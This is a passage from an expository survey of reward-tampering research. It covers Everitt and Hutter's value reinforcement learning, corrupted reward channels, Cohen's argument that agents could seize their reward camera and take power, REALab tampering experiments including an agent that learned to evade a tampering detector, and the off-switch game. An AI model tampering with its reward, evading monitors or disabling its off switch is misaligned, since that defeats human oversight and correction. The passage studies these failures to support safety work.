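The agent still learns from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make anyone more confident that there is milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

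An agent that directly maximizes the final formula using its current beliefs about the principal would, over several steps, have a reason to stop itself from learning, just as a TI-considering agent has a reason to avoid correction. The same problem arises in Armstrong's cake example if the agent judges its later actions by its present values. Even when it has no idea what the answer will be, it scores asking at 1 and not asking at 1.5.

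### How far the theorem reaches

Everitt and Hutter also tested the design in a small simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensors, and the agent could move to any state. One sensor was accurate, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always reported −3 and one always reported 3, the maximum. There were ten possible utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state whose sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only permitted actions, and under most settings only states with accurate sensors were permitted.

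The agent first had to work out C from B. In a state with an honest sensor, the probability of each reward equals the total probability of the utility functions that would give it. With seven possible rewards and ten functions, one honest state didn't provide enough equations, but two well-chosen ones did. Everitt and Hutter built B from the actual rules of the four sensors, so the agent knew exactly what each sensor would do. The simulation confirms that the mathematics works when an agent has such beliefs, but it doesn't test whether an agent could acquire them.

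The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. With more steps, an agent can interfere with its evidence before receiving it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess agent that plays White or Black depending on a coin flip and receives reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the rule so that it receives reward if its side loses. Whether or not it does this, it has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a White win and a one-half chance of being rewarded for a Black win, so it satisfies conservation of expected ethics. It reverses the rule anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger condition would prevent this, since reversing the rule changes which reward is correct given that the coin lands heads. Armstrong and colleagues propose that the right reward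 function should depend only on facts about the environment that the agent's policy can't affect.

Conservation also permits an agent to destroy its evidence. The blog post *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn’t enough* imagines an AI that learns by asking people questions and builds a robot to rewire them at random. The AI can't predict the answers, so its expected beliefs don't change, but the answers no longer depend on what people wanted. A sensor that swaps 1 and −1 could similarly pass the test in value reinforcement learning if u₁ and u₂ were equally likely, because the swap would leave the probability of each reading unchanged. Everitt and Hutter also list the swap as permitted in their example, but the beliefs there are 2/3 and 1/3, so it would double the probability of a reading of 1 after a loss and should fail the test. They expect agents to avoid such actions because altering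 a signal can never make it more informative, but that gives an agent a reason to leave the signal alone only if it has later decisions to make.

The theorem also requires B and C to match exactly wherever the sensor is accurate. In practice, an agent would learn B from experience, and C would come from assumptions about what people might want. Small errors could make the two differ in every state, and an exact test would then forbid every action. A looser test might allow some tampering. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much error the theorem can tolerate.

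Finally, Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. This assumption justifies learning from the observed reward as if it were the inner one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where it fails. A household robot steps into the shower and accidentally short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. If the robot treats the reading as accurate, it will conclude that its owner wants it to stand in the shower.

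The choice of possible utility functions also matters. If the set includes a function that values whatever the sensor reports, no reward can count against it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may do no harm if their prior probability is low enough, though the deeper problem is that the evidence may never distinguish a signal from what it refers to.

### What reward might be in a mind

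Many philosophers and neuroscientists use reinforcement learning to model motivation in people and animals, but it isn't obvious what in a brain corresponds to the reward. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk given in May 2026, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that the word "reward" has to serve two purposes that are in tension.

One job is to teach. In temporal-difference learning, an agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from each state. When it moves from s to s′ and receives r, it calculates an error and adjusts the estimate (discounting is left out here):

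δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α determines how far each error moves the estimate. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets some cheese, for a reward of 1. If it expected nothing, the error is 1, so the value of the sound goes up. Dopamine activity appears to encode this error. For reward to be used in learning this way, it has to be simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce. But reward is also supposed to be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve, and people try to achieve complicated things.

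Nativism identifies reward with innate signals triggered by food, sex and bodily harm. These signals are well suited to guiding learning. But if they were also people's goal, love and science would matter only as ways to get more of them, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. De Font-Reaulx objects that people regard pursuing signals in this way, as in compulsive doomscrolling, as a disorder and can resist it when they reflect.

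The goal-based view identifies reward with achieving the things a person wants for their own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. But people acquire many of these goals during their lives, presumably by learning. Learning needs something to aim at, and a goal can't provide that before the person has acquired it. Proving a theorem also seems to play a very different role in the mind from tasting sugar.

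On De Font-Reaulx's own view, evidentialism, the mind learns from innate reward signals because they provide evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which it estimates and tries to maximize. He compares this with vision, where a signal from the retina changes a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree and not about the retina. On this evidential interpretation, an outcome would have its value even without the signal, whereas the more usual, constitutive interpretation of reward holds that receiving the signal makes the outcome valuable to the agent.

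This avoids the regress in the goal-based view, because basic value stays fixed while a person's estimates of it change. It also allows for other kinds of evidence. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without tasting anything. An earlier blog post, *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, describes a diner who enjoys escamoles, then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. The diner reflects that people find eating insects disgusting whether or not it is bad for them. The disgust is therefore only weak evidence about the diner's values, so the diner partly restores the earlier estimate of the dish's value.

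The same distinction affects how machines should learn from people. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behavior, usually conflates reward with value by treating that function as the person's utility function. The inferred function can represent that someone values an outcome, but not why. A machine that also represented the diner's reasons could predict how the news about ant larvae would change the order.

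### The model with a hidden parameter

In de Font-Reaulx's formal model, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation o, the reward signal, with probability P(o | s, a, s′, θ), and it updates its belief b(θ) with Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) is proportional to b(θ) × P(o | s, a, s′, θ)

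The agent estimates a state's value by averaging its value under each possible θ, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to that θ. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which the signal always equals basic value. If the agent's model is correct and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, its beliefs converge to the true parameter, θ*.

Brains probably don't carry out this calculation in full, but temporal-difference learning can reach the same answer. The agent uses o in place of r in the update rule. With a separate estimate for each state, it is enough that the signal is right on average:

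E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

Suppose a meal has a basic value of 2 and produces a signal of 1 or 3 with equal probability. Over many meals the errors cancel out, and the agent's estimate settles at 2. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the errors don't cancel, and the agent will keep overrating sweets no matter how much it eats.

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size, and denies that anything in the world has to correspond to it. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness, and says that we could fully explain Kurt's behavior even if nothing were holy. But the convergence results assume that there is a true θ* to converge on. For a household robot, the owner's preferences provide one, at least roughly. If nothing is holy, it is hard to see what would make one of Kurt's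 signals misleading and another accurate. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned our minds to interpret reward signals in ways that steer us toward what is good for us. That would provide a standard for judging people's signals, but it requires an account of what is good for people.

### Whether such an agent would wirehead

De Font-Reaulx claims that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead, because it would be deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own goal. The agent could disregard a false signal once it knew where the signal came from, as people disregard an optical illusion.

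Treating reward as evidence isn't enough to stop an agent from rigging its sensor. The unconstrained agent in Everitt and Hutter's paper does so because it interprets the rigged reading as if the sensor hadn't been rigged. An agent that understood the sensor would know that the reading is certain under both functions, so its beliefs would stay at 2/3 and 1/3. Losing with a rigged sensor would then be worth −1/3, less than the neutral position.

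De Font-Reaulx's model allows for this, because the probability of a signal can depend on both θ and the state, which can include a rigged sensor. The claim is correct for an agent that knows how its tampering affects the signal and uses that knowledge both to predict the signal and to interpret it. Such an agent obeys conservation of expected ethics without a separate constraint. Everitt and Hutter considered this design in an appendix and thought it would probably solve the wireheading problem. But they feared that designers would usually find it too hard to specify how each state of the world distorts the reward, and their constraint was an attempt to do without that knowledge.

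A consistent agent can still be wrong about which signals are false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied an agent that maximizes expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. Suppose it is unsure about ten states, at most two of which give false rewards. After visiting them all, it stays in the one its beliefs favor. In the worst case, that state has a true reward of 0.1 and another has a true reward of 1, although nothing the agent has observed suggests this. It then loses 0.9 at every step, as much as a reward maximizer can lose. An agent with good prior beliefs would usually do better. But the result shows that de Font-Reaulx's argument covers only deliberate wireheading, and that an agent pursuing true reward can still stay in a corrupted state permanently.

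Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues say the problem arises because an ordinary reinforcement learner learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. The shower's sensor is the robot's only source of information about the shower. If the robot could also learn about the shower elsewhere, for example from a person in the kitchen or from stories about how people live, it could notice that these sources disagreed with the sensor. The researchers prove that if at most q states give false reports, an agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from more than 2q others (five, if two states are corrupted), because the true reports will always be in the majority.

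Temporal-difference learning is more vulnerable because its update rule doesn't use information about where a signal came from. If pressing a button produces a signal of 1, the estimated value of pressing it rises toward 1, even if the signal was supposed to be evidence of something else. The condition for convergence fails because the signal is no longer right on average. Metoyer's agents also learned from the numbers alone, and they also ended up filling their own signal. An agent that learns this way needs some further ability, such as reflection, to correct its estimates. People seem to have both this kind of learning and the ability to reflect, which may be why someone can know that another hour of scrolling will be worthless and still pick up the phone.

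## Whether an agent can tell the message from what it refers to

An agent that treats reward as evidence has to work out what the reward is evidence of. Arbital's *Environmental goals* illustrates the difficulty with a person who wants a robot to put an apricot on a plate and presses a button to reward the robot whenever they see one there. During training, the reward arrives exactly when an apricot is on the plate. A more capable robot could also get the reward by making fake apricots, taking over the button or feeding a signal straight into its own reward input.

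Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that learns its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

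### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

To isolate the problem, suppose that a magic box displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1, and never makes a mistake. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses the agent might form:

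- The distal hypothesis: the reward equals the number on the box.
- The proximal hypothesis: the reward equals the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same, so every past reward fits both hypotheses equally well. But the agent should improve the world if the distal hypothesis is true, and control what the camera sees if the proximal one is.

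The agent can test the distal and proximal hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 0.9, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, which supports the proximal hypothesis.

A simple calculation shows why the test is worth making. Suppose the agent can get the box to show 0.7 by honest work, but could get a reward of 1 at every step by controlling the camera. If the proximal hypothesis is right, finding out is worth 0.3 a step. Let p be the probability that the agent gives this hypothesis and N the number of steps it plans for, and suppose the test costs as much as one full reward. The test pays if

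p × 0.3 × N > 1

An agent that plans for a million steps should test the hypothesis even if p is only 1 in 300,000, while one that plans for five steps should do so only if p is above 67 percent.

Once the test has confirmed the proximal hypothesis, the agent's best long-term plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the threats to the camera. More energy can always reduce these risks a little further, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Cohen adds that it wouldn't be enough for the agent to hack its own memory to show a high reward, because people could still switch the computer off.

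The test shows only that the distal hypothesis fails to predict the number the agent receives. An agent that took its reward as a report about the box could still conclude that the paper had made the report unreliable, and the consistency constraint on value reinforcement learning was meant to rule out actions that have this effect. But the agent would need some reason to believe that its goal concerns the box and not the camera, and the rewards don't provide one.

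A designer might try to teach the agent the difference between the message and what it refers to by covering the camera a few times in training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as wrong. Cohen replies that the proximal hypothesis would still fit with a small change, which is that the reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Arbital raises a similar difficulty for any second signal that warns of false rewards, since a capable enough agent could interfere with that signal too. Cohen thinks it is worth studying whether many such exceptions could make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that an agent would ignore it.

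### Six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions about very advanced agents. The table lists each one with what seems to be the best objection.

| Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A skillful agent may have no goal that involves reward, as the researcher Alex Turner argues about trained agents |
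| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | An agent that already cares about the world may refuse a test that could change its goal |
| 3. It doesn't start with a very strong bias toward the distal hypothesis | The distal hypothesis may be much simpler, or fit much better with what the agent knows about people |
| 4. Testing the hypotheses costs little | People may notice the test and shut the agent down |
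| 5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward | Engineers can restrict what the agent is able to do |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat weaker opponents if it is possible to win | Its opponents may include AI systems that are just as capable |

Cohen answers the first objection with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. In each game it can learn what counts as success only from something it observes, such as the score. Any such observation is physical, so the agent could interfere with it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers some support for the first assumption. It proves that if an agent can achieve many different goals, its behavior determines an approximate model of how its environment changes. But the theorem doesn't cover hypotheses about where reward comes from.

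Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce agents that satisfy it. On the fourth assumption, he expects a brilliant agent to find experiments that require little sacrifice.

The third assumption is the least secure. Cohen accepts that it fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chess game, so the program would never consider the second. He thinks the simpler hypothesis loses some of its advantage once an agent has to understand cameras and computers for its work, because including a camera in the hypothesis then adds little complexity. But such an agent would probably also know a lot about people, including that they rarely care what number a camera records. That knowledge would favor the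 distal hypothesis about what people meant, but it would protect people only if the agent's goal were to do what they meant.

Cohen answers the sixth objection by arguing that an advanced agent could offer the other AI systems a deal in which they all receive maximum reward forever, and that they would have no reason to refuse. The deal would work only on systems that would seize control of their own rewards if they could. People might manage to build defending systems that wouldn't.

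In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigns a probability to each assumption and argues that the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind is above 35 percent. If the six assumptions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 84 percent for the chance of all six holding to be 35 percent, and that is a high probability to give the third.

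### Designs that break an assumption

Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches to avoiding the problem and their concerns about each. Cohen describes them in more detail in the interview.

A myopic agent cares only about rewards in the near future, so it has little to gain from an experiment or a long campaign for power. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world for the next hour's reward. But an agent might be able to break the clock that ends the hour, and designers would have to ask how long that would take. He also suggests sealing the agent and its human operator in a room and having the agent care only about rewards it receives before the door opens. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but it would gain nothing from events outside the room.

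A risk-averse agent keeps several models that fit its experience and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. If three models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for a drastic new plan, and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 for a familiar one, the new plan has the higher average, but the agent chooses the familiar one because its worst case is better. When every option looks bad, the agent lets a human mentor act and learns from the result. Cohen says the agent will eventually do at least as well as the mentor. How much better it can do depends on how pessimistic it is.

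Cohen would most like people to use imitation, in which an agent predicts what a person would do and does that. Since no person has ever taken over the world, an imitator that did so would be making an obvious error. Other safety researchers are less sure that imitators are safe, and pure imitation isn't designed to exceed human performance.

Quantilization is a compromise between imitation and maximization. A quantilizer imitates a person but chooses only from the actions they might take that rank highest by reward, such as the top tenth. But no imitator is certain what people would do, so it may give a one-in-a-million chance to a strange action that no person would take. A quantilizer that chooses from the best trillionth could then select that action as readily as any other, which makes it a maximizer in practice. Cohen suggests an imitator that gives no probability to actions it is unsure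 about and asks for another demonstration instead.

Inverse reinforcement learning has no reward signal, but the same ambiguity arises because the agent learns about human actions through a machine that records them. The agent could suppose that people act to bring about things they want in the world (the distal hypothesis) or to get records of human-like behavior into the machine (the proximal hypothesis). Every recorded action has had both effects. An agent that accepted the proximal hypothesis would seize the machine and keep entering such records. Cohen grants that an agent may find this hypothesis less plausible from the start than the one about the camera.

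### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, whose robot short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower, had already given a formal account of a closely related problem in 2017. A corrupt reward Markov decision process is an ordinary one with an added corruption function C, which does the same job as the delusion function in value reinforcement learning:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

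The definition covers badly chosen rewards as well as faulty sensors and wireheading. In one boat-racing game, an agent circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets while losing every race. The loop counts as a corrupt part of the game because its observed reward was high and its true reward was zero.

The researchers measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than it could have if it had known the true rewards. Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns an agent that can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Whatever this agent does, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any agent could suffer.

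The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image that looks the same to the agent. Suppose a robot can spend its time in the kitchen or the shower, and observes a reward of 1 in both:

| | True reward in the kitchen | True reward in the shower | Observed reward in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| World B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The robot has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends 90 of 100 steps in the kitchen, it earns 90 in world A and 10 in world B. The two totals always add up to 100, and the best possible total in each world is 100, so the robot's regret is at least 50 in one of them. To choose the kitchen because showers damage sensors, the robot would need knowledge that the rewards don't contain.

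Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. Suppose the robot can also go into the hall, and in each room it receives reports of the rewards for all three rooms. The true rewards are 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall and the shower. In the shower, the short circuit turns every report into 1.

| Where the robot is | Report on the kitchen | Report on the hall | Report on the shower |
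|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner receives only the report on the room it is in, so it sees 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 1 for the shower. Even if it knows that at most one room is corrupt, it can't tell which room is corrupt, or whether any is. A robot with all nine reports can work this out. If the shower's reports were right, both of the other rooms would have to be corrupt, but at most one can be. The shower must therefore be the corrupt room, and its true reward is 0.

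This is the majority rule from the previous section, with three views of each state and at most one corrupt state. A single view is enough if it comes from a state that the designers have made safe, such as the laboratory where they built the robot.

The method needs a limit on the number of corrupt states, because otherwise the robot couldn't rule out that the reports from the kitchen and the hall were both wrong in the same way. The limit plays the same role as the strong initial bias toward the distal hypothesis in Cohen's argument, and the designer has to supply both because observations can't. The method also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what the report is about. This assumption fails if a supervisor misjudges showers, because the supervisor will misjudge them wherever the robot asks.

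Sources of feedback differ in how well they meet these conditions. Stories can describe almost any situation and reach an agent almost anywhere, though an agent might find a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness. A person's actions mostly reveal the value of situations that person can easily reach, so the agent may have too few views to compare.

The 2017 paper shows how this can mislead an agent that learns from human actions. The agent watches a person in two states. In the second, it always sees the person take the action that suggests they want to stay. Either the person does want to stay, or they are trying to leave and the agent misperceives their actions there. The researchers chose the actions' chances of success so that both explanations predict the same movements. An agent that considers misperception unlikely concludes that the person prefers the second state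 and stays there permanently, even though it was not trying to corrupt its evidence. This example had to be more contrived than those for reward learners, so the researchers think agents that learn from human actions may be less vulnerable.

When an agent can't cross-check, choosing at random can limit the damage. In the paper's version of quantilization, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there, without imitating anyone. Suppose 1 state in 1,000 is corrupt and high rewards are plentiful. With the best threshold, about 0.97, at least 32 states qualify, so the chance of picking the corrupt one is about 3 percent. The agent loses at most 0.06 per step on average, while an agent that always chooses the highest observed reward can lose nearly all the reward.

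### Experiments with rewards the agent can move

REALab, the simulator that stores feedback in the distance between two blocks, let researchers test some of these ideas on neural networks. In its Unlock Door task, an agent moves around a large room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

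Kumar and colleagues describe three kinds of agent. One that learned from ordinary rewards ignored the apples and carried off the blocks. One that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone. The third received advice on the value of each action and, at each step, chose the action with the highest advised value. It collected apples until doing so brought it close to a block, then picked up the block. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be hard to avoid when a task involves the same things that provide the feedback. An assistant that talks to its supervisor all day has such a task, because the supervisor also provides its feedback.

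Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that accounts for its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximize the next score. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

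Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the agent then receives. If the agent asks about the action it takes, working brings 1 and pressing brings 10, so it learns to press. Now suppose it draws the two actions separately and chooses each half of the time:

| Action the agent asks about | Score if it worked | Score if it pressed the button | Average |
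|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The bonus raises both averages by 5, so work stays ahead by 1, the true difference. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to the score for every possible question. The supervisor doesn't have to recognize tampering or disapprove of it.

The experiments tested the method with two common kinds of learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates how good each action is, and policy gradients adjust the probabilities of actions directly. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

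| Agent in Unlock Door | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't influence | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from maximizing approval one step at a time, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The researchers also tried penalizing an ordinary agent whenever a trained detector noticed tampering, but the agent eventually learned to tamper in ways the detector missed.

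The proof doesn't cover what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for questions about themselves. An assistant would take such an action if it persuaded its user that persuasion is helpful. Suppose pressing the button adds 20 to the score for pressing and nothing to the score for working. An agent that presses half the time gets an average of 10 when it asks about pressing and 1 when it asks about work, so it learns to press more. If it presses only 1 percent of the time, the averages are 0.2 and 1, and it learns to press less. The researchers suspect this is why their method often works outside the conditions of the proof, as long as the agent rarely takes such actions at first.

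The simulated supervisor in these experiments was a network trained on the true rewards, so its approval scores already reflected how to do the task well. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never took and imagine what they would have led to.

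## Uncertainty about the objective

On the signal reading, an agent's uncertainty about reward is uncertainty about its environment, and it ends when the reward arrives. A slot machine player, for example, doesn't know what the next pull will pay but finds out when the coins drop. On the preference reading, the agent can remain uncertain after receiving a reward, because the number is at most evidence of what its principal wants. Similarly, someone who gives a friend a birthday present can't tell from a polite "thank you" whether the friend likes it.

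Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent that can't reduce its uncertainty about the reward function acts exactly as if it were certain of the average of the reward functions it considers possible. If an action is worth 10 to the principal with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, the agent treats it as worth 2. Uncertainty changes behavior only when the agent can learn more from the principal.

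### A game in which one player knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this learning as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The direct learner in the grid of rocks and diamonds was an agent of this kind.

At the start, chance draws a state and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players know the probabilities, but only the human sees θ. At each step both players observe the state s and choose actions, aᴴ for the human and aᴿ for the robot. They share one payoff, and the best pair of policies maximizes

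E[sum over t of γᵗ × R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

The robot's objective includes the reward, but the robot can't observe it and has to infer θ from what the human does. The robot also tries to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own. If the human makes coffee every morning, the robot in this game tries to get coffee for them, whereas a robot that copied their reward function would try to get coffee for itself.

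Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as an expert would with no robot watching. The main result of the 2016 paper is that this can be a poor way for the person to act. In its example, the human can make two office supplies in total, and the robot, after watching, can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples:

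| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

An expert working alone would make two staples, and the robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make far too many. Making one of each instead loses the human 0.02 but gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. For any θ, making two staples leads to a total value of 92 × (1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51. The human should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55). An expert working alone would have a reason to make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

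Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. In one illustration, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive route passed through both areas of high reward. Across the experiment, robots that had watched instructive routes later performed better. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented a much faster way to solve such games exactly. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human again taught, and the robot did better by interpreting the human's actions as teaching.

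A robot that doesn't interpret them this way can be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two block shapes. Shape A needs a block at the side next. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts out 75 percent sure of B. The person places a block at the side. An expert who wanted B would do that half the time, so the robot's probability for A rises only to

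0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still thinks B is more likely and puts the last block on top. Placing a block on top wouldn't have helped the person either, because the robot would have completed B from there too. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, since 0.4 is already the figure for a perfect expert. If the robot expects the person to teach it, it reasons that someone who wanted B would have placed the block on top, which fits only B, so it takes a block at the side to mean A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning solves a class of games in one step, provided that each goal can have its own action.

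### The off switch

Switching a robot off is another action that carries information. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering some action and has three choices. It can disable its off switch and act, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the human decide. Take the action worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and suppose the human knows which it is but makes the wrong decision at a rate e:

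| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an infallible human | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs at rate e | 10 × (1 − e) | −10 × e | 6 − 10e |

If the human is infallible, deferring is worth 4 more than acting, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Their result is a version of the theorem that free information never has negative value to a rational decision maker.

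The robot defers to a fallible human as long as 6 − 10e exceeds 2, which means e is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. For any action worth either 10 or −10 that the robot thinks is probably good, it defers exactly when the human is less likely to be mistaken than it is. If it is 99 percent sure of the action, it defers only to someone who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. If it is completely sure, it does not defer to anyone who might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the robot estimates the human's utilities from preferences the human communicates. If the human has limited rationality, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

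Whether a robot should defer also depends on how the human's decision relates to the value of the action. A robot learns nothing about that value from a person who presses the off switch at random, just as it would learn nothing from a random lightning strike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

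A robot made as uncertain as possible, so that it always defers, chooses worse actions to propose because it ignores good evidence about its user. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but reduced its usefulness, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When a reward maximizer would defer

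An agent that cares only about the numbers it receives may also leave its off switch alone. Let r be the reward it would receive if the action went ahead, and let its reward be 0 if the human stops it. Putting r in place of the human's utility in the formula for deference gives two conditions. The agent strictly prefers to defer if and only if

E[r × allowed] > 0 and E[r × stopped] < 0

Here "allowed" is 1 when the human would let the action proceed and 0 otherwise, and "stopped" is the reverse. On average, the actions the human allows must bring the agent positive reward, and the actions the human stops must be ones that would have brought it negative reward. These conditions don't depend on whether a veto is good for the human.

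If the received reward always equals the human's utility, the two kinds of agent behave identically and have the same threshold of 0.4. If the human is infallible but the agent's sensor reports 10 for a fraction f of the harmful outcomes, the reward maximizer's expected reward is 2 + 8f from acting and 6 from deferring, so it disables its switch if f is greater than 0.5. An agent that maximizes the human's utility and accounts for the faulty sensor values acting at 2 and deferring at 6, whatever f is.

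### A written reward function as evidence

The principal's instructions can also be evidence about the objective, even when they take the form of a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) opens with the example of an engineer named Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only those kinds of terrain. In use, the robot comes across lava, which Alice's reward function never penalized, so a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive straight through.

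Inverse reward design has the robot ask why Alice wrote what she did. It assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behavior in the environment they had in mind. If w is the written reward function, w* the true one and M the training environment, the model is

P(w | w*, M) is proportional to exp(β × the true value of the behavior that w produces in M)

The constant β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from w how probable each possible w* is. No test map contained lava, so a true reward function that severely penalizes lava explains Alice's choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot can therefore be fairly sure how she feels about grass but still unsure how she feels about lava.

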